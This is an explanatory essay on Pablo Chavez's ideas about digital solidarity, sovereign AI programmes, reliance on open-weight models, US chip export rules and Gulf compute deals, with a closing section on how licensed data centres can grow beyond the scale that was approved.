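# Pablo Chavez on sovereign AI, compute diplomacy and US AI export strategy

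## Who Pablo Chavez is, and his idea of digital solidarity

Pablo Chavez is an American researcher who writes about how governments buy, sell and try to control cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). His central claim is that most national programs for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, help that country manage its dependence on American technology without ending it. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), for example, he points out that a partner government may decide how an AI system behaves while the advanced chips, leading models and the cloud it runs on stay American or under American control. He concludes that the United States should keep selling its AI abroad, under clear rules that buyers can rely on.

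Chavez was senior counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee and later chief counsel to Senator John McCain, according to his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He then worked on public policy at Google, set up LinkedIn's policy department starting in 2014, and ran US public policy for Microsoft after it bought LinkedIn. From 2018 to 2022 he led Google Cloud's global public policy team, where his work included digital sovereignty. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and holds a similar non-resident post at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

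He also advises corporations and nonprofits, but neither CNAS nor CSET names them in describing his work. The author's note under his best-known essay, from June 2022, lists his former posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft but doesn't mention that he had left Google only that February. These ties matter because American cloud companies stand to gain from most of what he recommends. One exception is his support for rules that make it easier for customers to move their data to a competitor.

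### The AI stack, with an example from Taiwan

An AI service rests on several layers of technology, called the AI stack. From bottom to top, the layers are chips, the data centers and cloud services that use them, data, models, and the applications that people use. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Chavez uses "chips" and "GPUs" interchangeably in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), a report for CSET.

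The layers can come from different countries. Chavez gave an example from Taiwan in *The Case for Digital Solidarity*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up. Taiwan's government was worried because chatbots from mainland China were becoming popular there. Chavez said that if you asked Baidu's Ernie chatbot who the new president of Taiwan was, it would give the right name, then add that it didn't matter because Taiwan and China are one country. So the government developed its own language model, TAIDE. It started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which means that others can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Taiwan trained the model further, largely on text from Taiwanese media and government. Chavez guessed that this training probably used American infrastructure.

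TAIDE's data and answers are therefore Taiwanese, but much of the underlying technology is American. Meta cannot easily take back weights that Taiwan has already downloaded, though it can stop publishing new ones. The US government can restrict access to hardware, however, because it applies export controls to the most advanced AI chips. These controls let it license, condition or forbid sending technology abroad. Few countries can avoid them by buying elsewhere, because American and Chinese firms lead in most layers of the stack, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*.

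Digital sovereignty is the idea that a state should control the digital technology its society depends on. TAIDE gives Taiwan only part of that control. Chavez said he would like to think of TAIDE as "AI solidarity" rather than sovereignty.

### The 2022 essay

He had introduced the word two years earlier in *Toward Digital Solidarity*, an essay that the national security site Lawfare published in June 2022. The essay is about cloud computing in Europe after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI hardly appears in it. During the pandemic, governments had learned how far they relied on foreign suppliers for vaccines, medical equipment and microchips. After the invasion, Europe's reliance on Russian energy became a security problem. Chavez argued that both events sped up an existing turn toward digital sovereignty, which he called "more a malleable political slogan than a policy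 strategy".

Most of the essay is about France. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which gave American law enforcement explicit authority to demand data that American companies store overseas. US officials said the authority already existed. This did not reassure many Europeans, who remembered Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance, and the EU's top court later held (in the *Schrems II* case) that American law did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. French officials also worried that if Washington imposed sanctions on a country, a European bank that did business there could lose its American cloud service. This concern was no longer hypothetical, because the West had just disconnected Russia from the SWIFT payments network.

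In May 2021 France answered with a "Trusted Cloud" label. To sell to the public sector and critical industries, a provider had to pass a strict security certification called SecNumCloud, keep its servers in France, and be European and European-owned. American companies could take part only through French partners. Microsoft agreed to license its cloud technology to Bleu, a new company that Orange and Capgemini would own. Google made a similar arrangement with the defense group Thales, which would hold the majority stake and manage the encryption keys. Chavez still led Google Cloud's policy team at the time. French competitors and politicians of several parties complained that this was too lenient, and the government tightened the certification, limiting shareholders from outside the EU to 39 percent of a provider.

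Chavez thought France was drifting toward a closed system, and his case against that is mainly economic, because separate data centers and joint ventures cost money. He cites an estimate by the accounting firm KPMG that the European cloud market will be worth 560 billion euros by 2030, about half of it in software sold as an online service. He argues that European firms can capture much of that half even if they build on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. On Tech'ed Up he recalled a European official telling Google that America had Boeing and Europe had Airbus, and that Europe wanted the same in the cloud. He replied that Europe could build its Airbus on top of American infrastructure. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about growth, but it does little to address the fear of losing access to American services, since every European company that builds on an American cloud has more to lose if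 that happens.

Chavez's alternative is digital solidarity, which he defines as a route to technological self-determination through "partnerships and alliances among open, democratic, and rule-bound societies". It differs from self-sufficiency because members keep their markets open to one another and accept restrictions only where these are necessary and proportionate to a critical aim. Some restrictions would meet that test, and Chavez notes that the Pentagon also dictates where contractors may store sensitive data, much as France does. Digital solidarity differs from dependence because members must preserve competition among suppliers, so that no country is locked into a single foreign partner.

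He asked five things of governments:

- The United States and the EU should negotiate an agreement under the CLOUD Act that limits when American police can go to a cloud company for a customer's data. If the customer is a large European firm or a government agency, they should go to the customer. The deal should also cover the data access practices of EU member states.
- Washington should acknowledge that Europeans want their own digital growth, and make the case that partnership gets them there faster.
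- Both sides should talk candidly about the fear of a cut-off, and back common standards that let customers move data between clouds and run the same software on several.
- They should harmonize their security rules. A French requirement to keep servers in France would become a requirement to keep them in any country that has joined the network and agreed to its standards.
- They should set up a Transatlantic Cloud Partnership, which other democracies could later join.

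The third request is the weak one, because portability protects a customer against a bad vendor but much less against the vendor's government. By Chavez's own account, only American and Chinese companies offer advanced cloud services on a global scale, and the European ones are much smaller. A bank that leaves Microsoft for Google is still subject to the same US sanctions. In 2022, Chavez asked Washington to discuss this problem, but not to accept binding limits on its own powers.

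### From Lawfare to the State Department

The Biden administration adopted the phrase in May 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States was committed "not to 'digital sovereignty' but 'digital solidarity'", as Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* reported. His department centered its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) on the idea. The strategy's first endnote credits Chavez's essay as the place where the idea "was first promoted".

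The strategy took the name "digital solidarity" and the contrast with sovereignty from Chavez. He said on Tech'ed Up that he learned of the note when a friend called him after publication, which suggests he had no part in drafting the strategy. Congress had ordered one in a defense bill, so some document would have appeared without him. Much of the rest of the document is ordinary cyber diplomacy and covers far more than his transatlantic cloud.

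The State Department defined digital solidarity as "a willingness to work together on shared goals", which includes backing one another up and strengthening partners' own abilities. Adam Segal, the strategy's principal author, described three components to GovCIO Media & Research in *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy*: helping countries build their digital systems, coming to their aid after an attack, and training their people. For example, Costa Rica received a $25 million package after ransomware crippled government services, and Albania got more than $50 million in assistance after an attack that Washington attributed to Iran. The strategy covers the cloud, undersea cables, satellites, 5G networks and AI, and it gives emerging economies priority among the partners who need help.

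The department was less accommodating than Chavez on sovereignty. It promised to keep arguing against data localization, digital services taxes and other barriers to market access, including those that close allies favored. It offered to reach "a common understanding" with partners about the fair and safe use of cloud services, but did not take up the portability standards he had proposed. A French official could reasonably have read those passages as the old American trade position, renamed to sound friendlier.

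Chavez was more generous, calling the strategy the first in which the US government had used "strategic empathy" toward countries that were drifting away from the open internet, and a roadmap for compromise with them. His own emphasis had shifted a little by then. He said that democracies had moved toward sovereignty for some legitimate reasons, and that the United States, often with good cause, had adopted policies that could also be called sovereignty policies. He said using American infrastructure should be "a partnership of choice, not a forced partnership". He also wanted American companies and their allies to compete with China for networks in Africa and Latin America, which the 2022 essay had not discussed.

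When Segal and Chavez appeared together in *What is Digital Solidarity?* (2024), a George Washington University webinar, the organizers noted that digital solidarity seemed to conflict with American export controls on semiconductors. The US asks its partners to rely on its technology while also deciding which of them may buy the best chips. The 2022 essay, which focuses on cloud services, does little to explain how these policies fit together.

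### Objections, and a case for revival

The most developed criticism of digital solidarity is Tianyu Fang and Tim Hwang's *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024), published by the think tank New America. It compares the idea with the "freedom to connect" that Hillary Clinton promoted as secretary of state in 2010, and argues that the two rest on equally shaky assumptions. Clinton's campaign assumed that the internet would favor democracy and that American companies would dominate it, but China proved that a government could censor the web and still produce world-class technology firms.

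One is that democracies make technology that respects rights and autocracies make technology that violates them. As counterexamples, Fang and Hwang cite Clearview AI's facial recognition software in American police departments, Israel's use of the technology on Palestinians, and the National Security Agency's mass surveillance. They want Washington to hold American producers to the standard it sets for Chinese ones. The State Department had partly conceded this, writing that the success of its efforts depended partly on "consistency and action at home". Chavez partly answers this too, since he first asked for limits on American police access to foreign data. But he never says who decides whether a country counts as "rule-bound", or what happens when a member no longer is.

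Fang and Hwang would also limit the competition to a handful of critical sectors and leave room for cooperation in areas such as electric cars, where Chinese firms are ahead. This objection applies far more to the State Department, whose ambitions cover the whole stack, than to an essay about cloud services.

Their argument about standards is harder for Chavez to answer. They say that China's rules on AI and data privacy often resemble Western ones and that agreement on guardrails for a risky technology matters more than national advantage, so technical experts from both sides should write the standards together. Chavez's essay presents China as a rival supplier and the model of a closed system. He can reply that hosting a ministry's files raises a different question from setting a safety standard, because hosting depends on which government can demand the files. That seems right as far as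 it goes, but it leaves a club of democracies with nothing to propose on problems it cannot solve alone.

Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, thought the same strategy offered a way past the "democracies versus autocracies" pitch because it let Washington work with different countries on selected issues. Fang and Hwang had seen in it a world of two camps. The text supports both readings. Blinken offered to work with "any country or actor" committed to open and safe technology, but the section on telecommunications rules out suppliers under an authoritarian government's control.

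Basu was writing after US policy had changed. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States led in AI and meant to stay ahead, and the American delegation refused to sign the final declaration. Basu's chapter in *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (2025), a collection edited by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, urges the Trump administration to revive digital solidarity out of self-interest. Basu argues that developing countries choose suppliers on price, quality and risk, with little regard for ideology. India bought from Huawei until Chinese and Indian soldiers clashed on the border, and many Indonesians think surveillance by the United States and its allies is no better than China's. To compete, Basu argues, the United States has to offer better, cheaper products that still protect users' rights, and stay in the international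 bodies that write the rules.

Basu's example shows how hard the first part is. Open RAN is an American-backed approach to mobile networks that lets operators mix equipment from different makers, and the US government has paid for trials and training in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. Some experts say it has barely reduced Chinese vendors' market share, though others expect it to become viable with 6G. Goodwill and modest grants may not be enough where Huawei is cheaper and already in place. The United States starts from a much stronger position in cloud services and AI, which helps Chavez's case, but that strength also makes its partners nervous.

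Introducing the collection, Feldstein described the mood among governments: "Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in." By February 2026 the Trump administration was itself offering to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology, and Chavez was writing about whether AI built that way would really be sovereign.

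## What sovereign AI is, and how much independence it brings

Governments began building their own AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) surveys these efforts and defines sovereign AI as a government policy of having domestic organizations develop, run and control the country's AI models, infrastructure and data. The idea grew out of digital sovereignty but usually costs more, because a government that wants its own AI has to buy or build it, whereas France could restrict American clouds with a certification rule.

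Chavez found two main strategies. One is to develop a national language model, as Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were doing. The other is to acquire computing infrastructure, which lets a government decide who uses it. Canada, for example, planned to spend about $1.5 billion on compute, partly to help researchers and start-ups that had trouble getting it elsewhere.

Governments most often said they were building models because of language. They worried that models trained mainly on English would crowd out their own languages and cultures. In 2023, for instance, Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a model that gave the date of National Day as October 1, which is China's National Day. Governments also wanted economic growth, influence abroad and a seat in international talks on AI rules. Some feared losing access to foreign technology. Australia's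 national science agency warned that foreign models could become too expensive or change abruptly.

By February 2026, when he wrote *The Sovereignty Gap*, Chavez had a different list. He now saw governments responding to six pressures:

- keeping sensitive data under domestic jurisdiction
- keeping critical AI services running through disruptions
- ensuring security and oversight under national law
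- developing the domestic economy
- avoiding lock-in to a single provider
- preserving national languages and culture

Language had moved from first to last on the list, though Chavez doesn't say that he ranked the items. Influence abroad and the seat at the table were no longer listed. The earlier worry about losing foreign technology was now split into two items, continuity and lock-in, and legal control over data had become a separate concern. Europeans had many of the same worries about American clouds in 2022, and a national chatbot that writes good Swedish does little to address them.

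### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore launched SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) in 2023 with a budget of about $52 million. The government cited a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities" in large language models, and wanted models that could handle 11 regional languages, including Thai and Vietnamese. The developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in existing models.

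The team trained the first version from scratch on 980 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word). The largest model had 7 billion parameters. Chavez reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages, but that GPT-4 was much better overall.

For the second version, the team started from Meta's Llama 3, continued its training on regional text, and then taught it to follow instructions in the region's languages. The third version, released in November 2024, started from Google's Gemma 2. Chavez doesn't explain why Singapore stopped training from scratch, but adapting an open-weight model costs far less. SEA-LION's second version also generally beat other open models in the region's languages.

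Singapore therefore gave up some independence to get a better model. It hadn't been fully independent before either, because it had trained the first version on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud and distributed it through two American companies, GitHub and Hugging Face. It has kept the ability to switch, so if Meta stops publishing weights, the team can build on another developer's, as it has already done.

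### Managing dependence

Chavez concluded that sovereign AI is often "more about managing dependencies than eliminating them". He compared the result to a Jenga tower in which a government holds enough of the pieces to understand the technology and react when markets or politics change. The government still lacks the full control that India, for example, has over its satellite navigation system.

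In 2024 he supported this partly by comparing the scale of public and private investment. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing program, had up to about $2 billion for AI to split among potentially dozens of initiatives. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had spent more than $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the first six months of that year. France was paying about $44 million to add 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips to Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, while Microsoft planned to install 25,000 advanced GPUs in its French data centers by the end of 2025.

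Some governments have since spent much more. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which dates from November 2025, has a budget of $3.54 billion and over 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But Abu Dhabi still depends on American suppliers, because Nvidia makes the chips and Oracle operates the cloud.

Chavez did not want Washington to discourage such programs. He proposed an AI Cooperation Forum in which allies would develop their own systems while sharing knowledge and investing together. He hoped to steer many of the projects toward digital solidarity.

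### The Sovereign AI Index

The 2024 essay relied on a few dozen examples. Chavez later counted projects more systematically with two CNAS colleagues, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon. CNAS published their Sovereign AI Index in April 2026 as *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. It includes only projects with government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. It excludes the United States and China, which together have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI.

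The first release covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. An update in August raised the total to 184 projects in 67 countries. The accompanying analysis, CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), dates 41 projects to the first half of 2026, so a few of the 45 additions must be older projects found later. The pace has dropped slightly from the second half of 2025, when governments started 51 projects. All ten countries that joined the list in 2026 are lower- or middle-income, among them Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

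Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. India has 11 projects, more than any other country, while 40 percent of the countries have only one.

The investment totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. They can't show how much computing power a government has obtained. The project counts don't reflect size, so a $4.2 million computing center at the University of Cape Town has the same weight as Abu Dhabi's cloud, which costs over 800 times as much. Because the definition requires public money, the index can also miss private data centers and models that add to a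 country's capacity.

The supplier figures are the best evidence for Chavez's thesis. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, and its true share is probably higher because some entries don't list a chip supplier. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve an American company.

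The share of sovereign AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in April to 37 percent in August, and among new projects it was about half. If these projects actually use no foreign technology, sovereign AI is bringing more independence than Chavez expected.

Individual entries suggest otherwise. South Korea's A.X K1 is a 519-billion-parameter model that a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch, with government funding, to reduce reliance on foreign models. Its entry lists only Korean partners, but the team trained it on as many as 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million supercomputing center for health research, has only Spanish and EU partners so far, but its entry doesn't specify any chips. Some of the increase may disappear once new projects choose their suppliers.

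### Whose models governments build on

Chavez looked at the model projects separately in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), using index data up to January 2026. Of 50 language model projects, 23 disclosed that they built on an existing open-weight model. Several used more than one, so base models were used 36 times in all. Llama accounted for 14 of those uses, models from the French company Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six, and Alibaba's Qwen for five.

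The August update to the index lists Llama in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base model, or 56 percent. The January figure was 39 percent, but it was a share of uses rather than projects, so the two percentages don't show that Llama became more widely used.

Mistral gained little at this layer from Europe's interest in sovereignty, though it had seemed well placed to benefit. After Poland announced its PLLuM model in February 2025, no new project in the index built on Mistral for the rest of the year. European governments increasingly trained models from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus and Spain with ALIA. Mistral did continue to expand in sovereign cloud services.

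Four projects using Qwen were announced in 2025, one in each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the UAE. The only earlier project was SEA-LION, which may have started using Qwen after it was announced. The index dates projects by their announcement, and Chavez did not mention Qwen when he described SEA-LION in 2024.

The UAE's project is the most significant. In September 2025, G42, the country's state-aligned AI conglomerate, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5. The release came only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data center campus that relies on American chips. The UAE accepted American hardware without committing to American models, but it still depends on Washington because K2-Think needs chips to run.

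Chavez calculated that at one new project every three months, Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new sovereign builds by the end of 2027. On a CNAS panel in June 2026, Saif Khan also expected calls for sovereignty to move much of the world toward Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The August data suggest slower growth for Qwen, since Egypt was the only new country using it. However, Kazakhstan had built its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI.

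All of this depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta's AI chief said that its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez saw signs that Alibaba was also becoming more closed. Meta still publishes smaller models, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Beijing's decisions therefore matter at least as much as Meta's.

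Beijing has started to tighten its rules. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt access through an application programming interface (API), where customers send requests to a model the provider runs. Later that month, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Chilukuri saw a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

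The API exemption is of little use to a government that wants control, because the Chinese company can still change the model behind the API or cut off the customer. Governments chose Qwen because they could download it, retrain it and run it on their own machines, and the draft would restrict that kind of use.

How much they would lose is unclear. ChinaTechNews reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas within a week of the proposal. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) had already expected a system in which China releases basic capabilities freely, reviews frontier ones and keeps the most sensitive models at home. Such a system would probably not restrict models of the size SEA-LION uses.

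Some critics doubt that Chinese weights offer independence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A September 2026 essay in Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidized equipment that brought Chinese companies into Ethiopia's telecom network, and calls the weights useless without the technology around them. That last claim is too strong, because anyone can run Qwen on Nvidia chips without buying anything from China, though they will still depend on Alibaba for the next version.

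### How much independence is possible

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, reaches conclusions close to Chavez's. It finds that almost no country can feasibly control the full stack, and recommends "managed interdependence" instead. Under this approach, a government would work out what it depends on at each layer, decide where it can realistically change that, and then diversify its suppliers and require technical standards that make switching easier.

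They think most countries have the best chance of controlling applications, which they can adapt to local languages and laws. This is sensible advice for a government worried about culture or economic value, but less useful to one worried about continuity, because an application that runs on a foreign cloud stops working if the cloud does.

The report is not independent support for Chavez, since Tanner and colleagues thank him for his input and draw on his 2024 essay. Brookings also lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors, though it says donations did not influence the findings.

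CSET, where Chavez also has a post, has published a framework based on "partial sovereignty". It places countries on a spectrum between a closed national stack and a fully open one, according to why they want control and which layers they build themselves. France, whose main motive is technological sovereignty, backs Mistral and domestic chip designers while working with Nvidia. The framework lists soft power as Singapore's main motive, which is hard to reconcile with the strategic need Singapore cited for SEA-LION.

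The spectrum describes AI sovereignty better than a choice between independence and dependence does, but the framework includes no way to measure where a country stands on it. According to the framework's advice to Washington, the United States can stay closely tied to its allies' AI through "critical chokepoints" such as advanced chips and cloud services, which is what many of those allies fear.

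The best case for more independence starts with a smaller goal than building the full stack, such as keeping a tax office running during a dispute with Washington. A government doesn't have to make its own chips to do that. As CNAS maintains, building national data centers only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, but some layers are riskier than others. An American cloud company can suspend a service immediately, while GPUs that a government already owns would normally keep working for years, even if it couldn't buy replacements or get software updates. If the government also holds the weights of the model it uses, it has time to find an alternative.

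More governments are preparing for this. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and they now make up about 40 percent of all model projects in the index. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of a cut-off. These models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But some tasks don't need a frontier model. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is weak by 2026 standards, though, and one canton's translations can't show how much of a government's work a modest model could handle.

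This approach leaves a country with less capable AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no state can maximize investment in domestic control, access to the best systems, and policy coherence all at once. The capability gap will widen if the leading models continue to improve faster than the national ones.

A country can also gain security by making something that others need. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends specializing in part of the AI supply chain as one of four approaches, and *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that countries coordinate their specializations. Even the United States relies on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, South Korea for memory, and the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking equipment. Threatening to withhold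 any of these would harm everyone, but it gives those countries bargaining power that Ghana and Paraguay can't match.

Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon accept that the demand for independence will continue. They wrote in August that no country, not even America's closest allies, would agree to rely completely on American AI, and that Washington should aim to be the "sovereign partner of choice". Advanced chips are Washington's strongest offer and also the easiest for it to withhold.

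## Compute deals as diplomacy, and the rules Chavez wants for them

Few countries can get advanced AI chips without Washington's consent, so the United States can trade access to them for influence. In his October 2025 brief for CSET, Chavez calls this "compute-enabled diplomacy". A partner country buys American chips and cloud services, and its ministries and companies build their own systems on them. Switching then becomes expensive, which gives the partner a lasting reason to accept American rules on security and use.

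In 2024 Chavez wrote that export controls could draw partners toward the United States or drive them away. The UAE seemed to be moving closer to American companies and away from Chinese ones after Washington slowed the country's chip purchases. But other countries might respond to restrictions by keeping American firms out of their AI projects or by turning to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 allies and partners in Tier 1 could import advanced chips with few restrictions. Most countries were in Tier 2, which capped the computing power they could import. Countries in Tier 3, including China and Russia, could buy almost no advanced chips.

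Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 2. Two European commissioners objected that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Chavez and the center's chief of staff, Matthew Eitel, argued that the frontline states of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania already took part in the main export control systems and had promised to keep American technology from being diverted. They didn't ask President Trump to scrap the rule, but if he kept it, they wanted him to move the four countries to Tier 1 and to state publicly any security concerns and the standards a country had to meet.

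By October, Chavez's objection was broader. He wrote in the CSET brief that the rule had imposed "inflexible national categories", and that partners couldn't tell why they were in the lower tier. Without knowing whether Washington distrusted their politics, their safeguards or their plans for the chips, those governments couldn't do much to address its concerns.

Some analysts wanted to fix the tiers. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping them but treating India, Israel and Poland better. Muzikarova (2025) warned that Central and Eastern Europeans might look to China if they couldn't rely on America. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, about when enforcement was due to begin.

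It didn't formally replace the Diffusion Rule. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, explained that the Biden administration had folded earlier limits on Chinese companies abroad into that rule. So once enforcement stopped, subsidiaries of Chinese firms in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department didn't clarify until May 31, 2026 that such sales need a license.

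### Four deals in the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred individual deals. The CSET brief compares four, two in the UAE and two in Saudi Arabia. G42 is the partner in both Emirati deals. The Saudi partner is HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The table gives the terms as Chavez found them in October 2025.

| Deal | Who owns it | Who operates it | What binds the parties |
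|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE, 2024) | G42 owns the data centers; Microsoft has a minority stake in G42 | Microsoft runs the cloud; G42 runs the buildings | A contract between the companies, plus US export license conditions |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | G42 | American firms are to run the AI systems; G42 runs the site | A US–UAE partnership whose security terms were still under negotiation |
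| AWS–HUMAIN AI Zone (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | Joint investment; ownership of the buildings undisclosed | Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the cloud; HUMAIN runs Saudi models | Ordinary export controls; no disclosed security agreement |
| NVIDIA–HUMAIN AI factories (Saudi Arabia, 2025) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Ordinary export controls; no disclosed security agreement |

Chavez calls the result hybrid sovereignty. The Gulf states own some layers of the stack, while the others come with foreign technology and obligations. The balance varies widely between deals, and HUMAIN has the most freedom in its deal with Nvidia.

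Microsoft's deal has the tightest terms. The company invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between companies, though both governments had a say in it. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter. G42 must screen its customers to keep out Chinese entities, and if it breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The text is not public, but the agreement appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft itself operates, which would leave out G42's projects with other suppliers. Chavez, a former Microsoft executive, treats it as a model for other agreements.

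Stargate UAE is much larger. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April, Iran's armed forces published a map that claimed to show Stargate's location. Officials now expect to spread the planned 5-gigawatt campus across several sites, with air defenses and some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

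In August 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that an AWS cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch that year. This is probably the $5.3 billion cloud region that AWS had already planned, which Chavez treats as separate from the AI Zone. In October, HUMAIN announced that it would expand its Nvidia partnership by up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A few weeks later it signed $667 million in infrastructure financing, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

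Chavez hopes such deals will also spread democratic values, though he acknowledges that neither country is a democracy. The deals fall well short of digital solidarity. The terms he reports cover security, Chinese companies and the diversion of chips, but none would limit surveillance or protect free expression.

The influence has limits even when it comes to China. Reuters says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but G42 still helped build K2-Think on a Chinese model.

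### How a site can outgrow its license

The CSET brief lists six risks. One is scale-driven drift. The other five are:

- The host country usually owns the buildings, so its authority over them may outweigh American influence.
- No US agency monitors how partners use American AI once it is abroad. Washington can revoke a license, but only after something has gone wrong.
- Chips or model weights may leak to third parties, and partners may develop their own norms for using AI even if nothing leaks.
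- American companies may come to depend on Gulf money, which could influence their decisions and US policy.
- Every deal has different terms, and Washington rarely explains why.

Dependence on Gulf money has become more pressing since Chavez wrote. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE. The six risks do not include a missile strike, which has so far done more visible damage to American computing in the Gulf than any of them.

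Drift happens when a licensed site changes in small steps until it is effectively beyond American oversight. Chavez imagines a Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed GPUs. To meet demand, the operator adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change is minor and seems to follow the rules, so US officials never reassess the whole site.

Suppose the operator of a 100,000-GPU site adds 3,000 GPUs ten times. Each addition is only 3 percent of the original site, but together they bring the total to 130,000. The site is now 30 percent larger than the one officials approved, and they have never asked whether its security and audits are adequate for that size.

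Chavez wants officials to reassess sites as expansions add up, but he doesn't propose a threshold. One option would be to review the whole site each time it has grown by 10 percent since the last review. In the example, the fourth addition would trigger a review at 112,000 GPUs and the eighth another at 124,000. A chip count alone would miss upgrades in which an operator replaces old chips with faster ones. Chavez suggests also looking at power capacity and computing density.

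Power capacity matters because a site can have far more of it than its first chips need. HUMAIN's new 84 megawatts will power about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, 1 gigawatt could power more than 300,000 GPUs. Chavez expected the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE to hold around 100,000, so the operator might be able to triple that number without adding power capacity.

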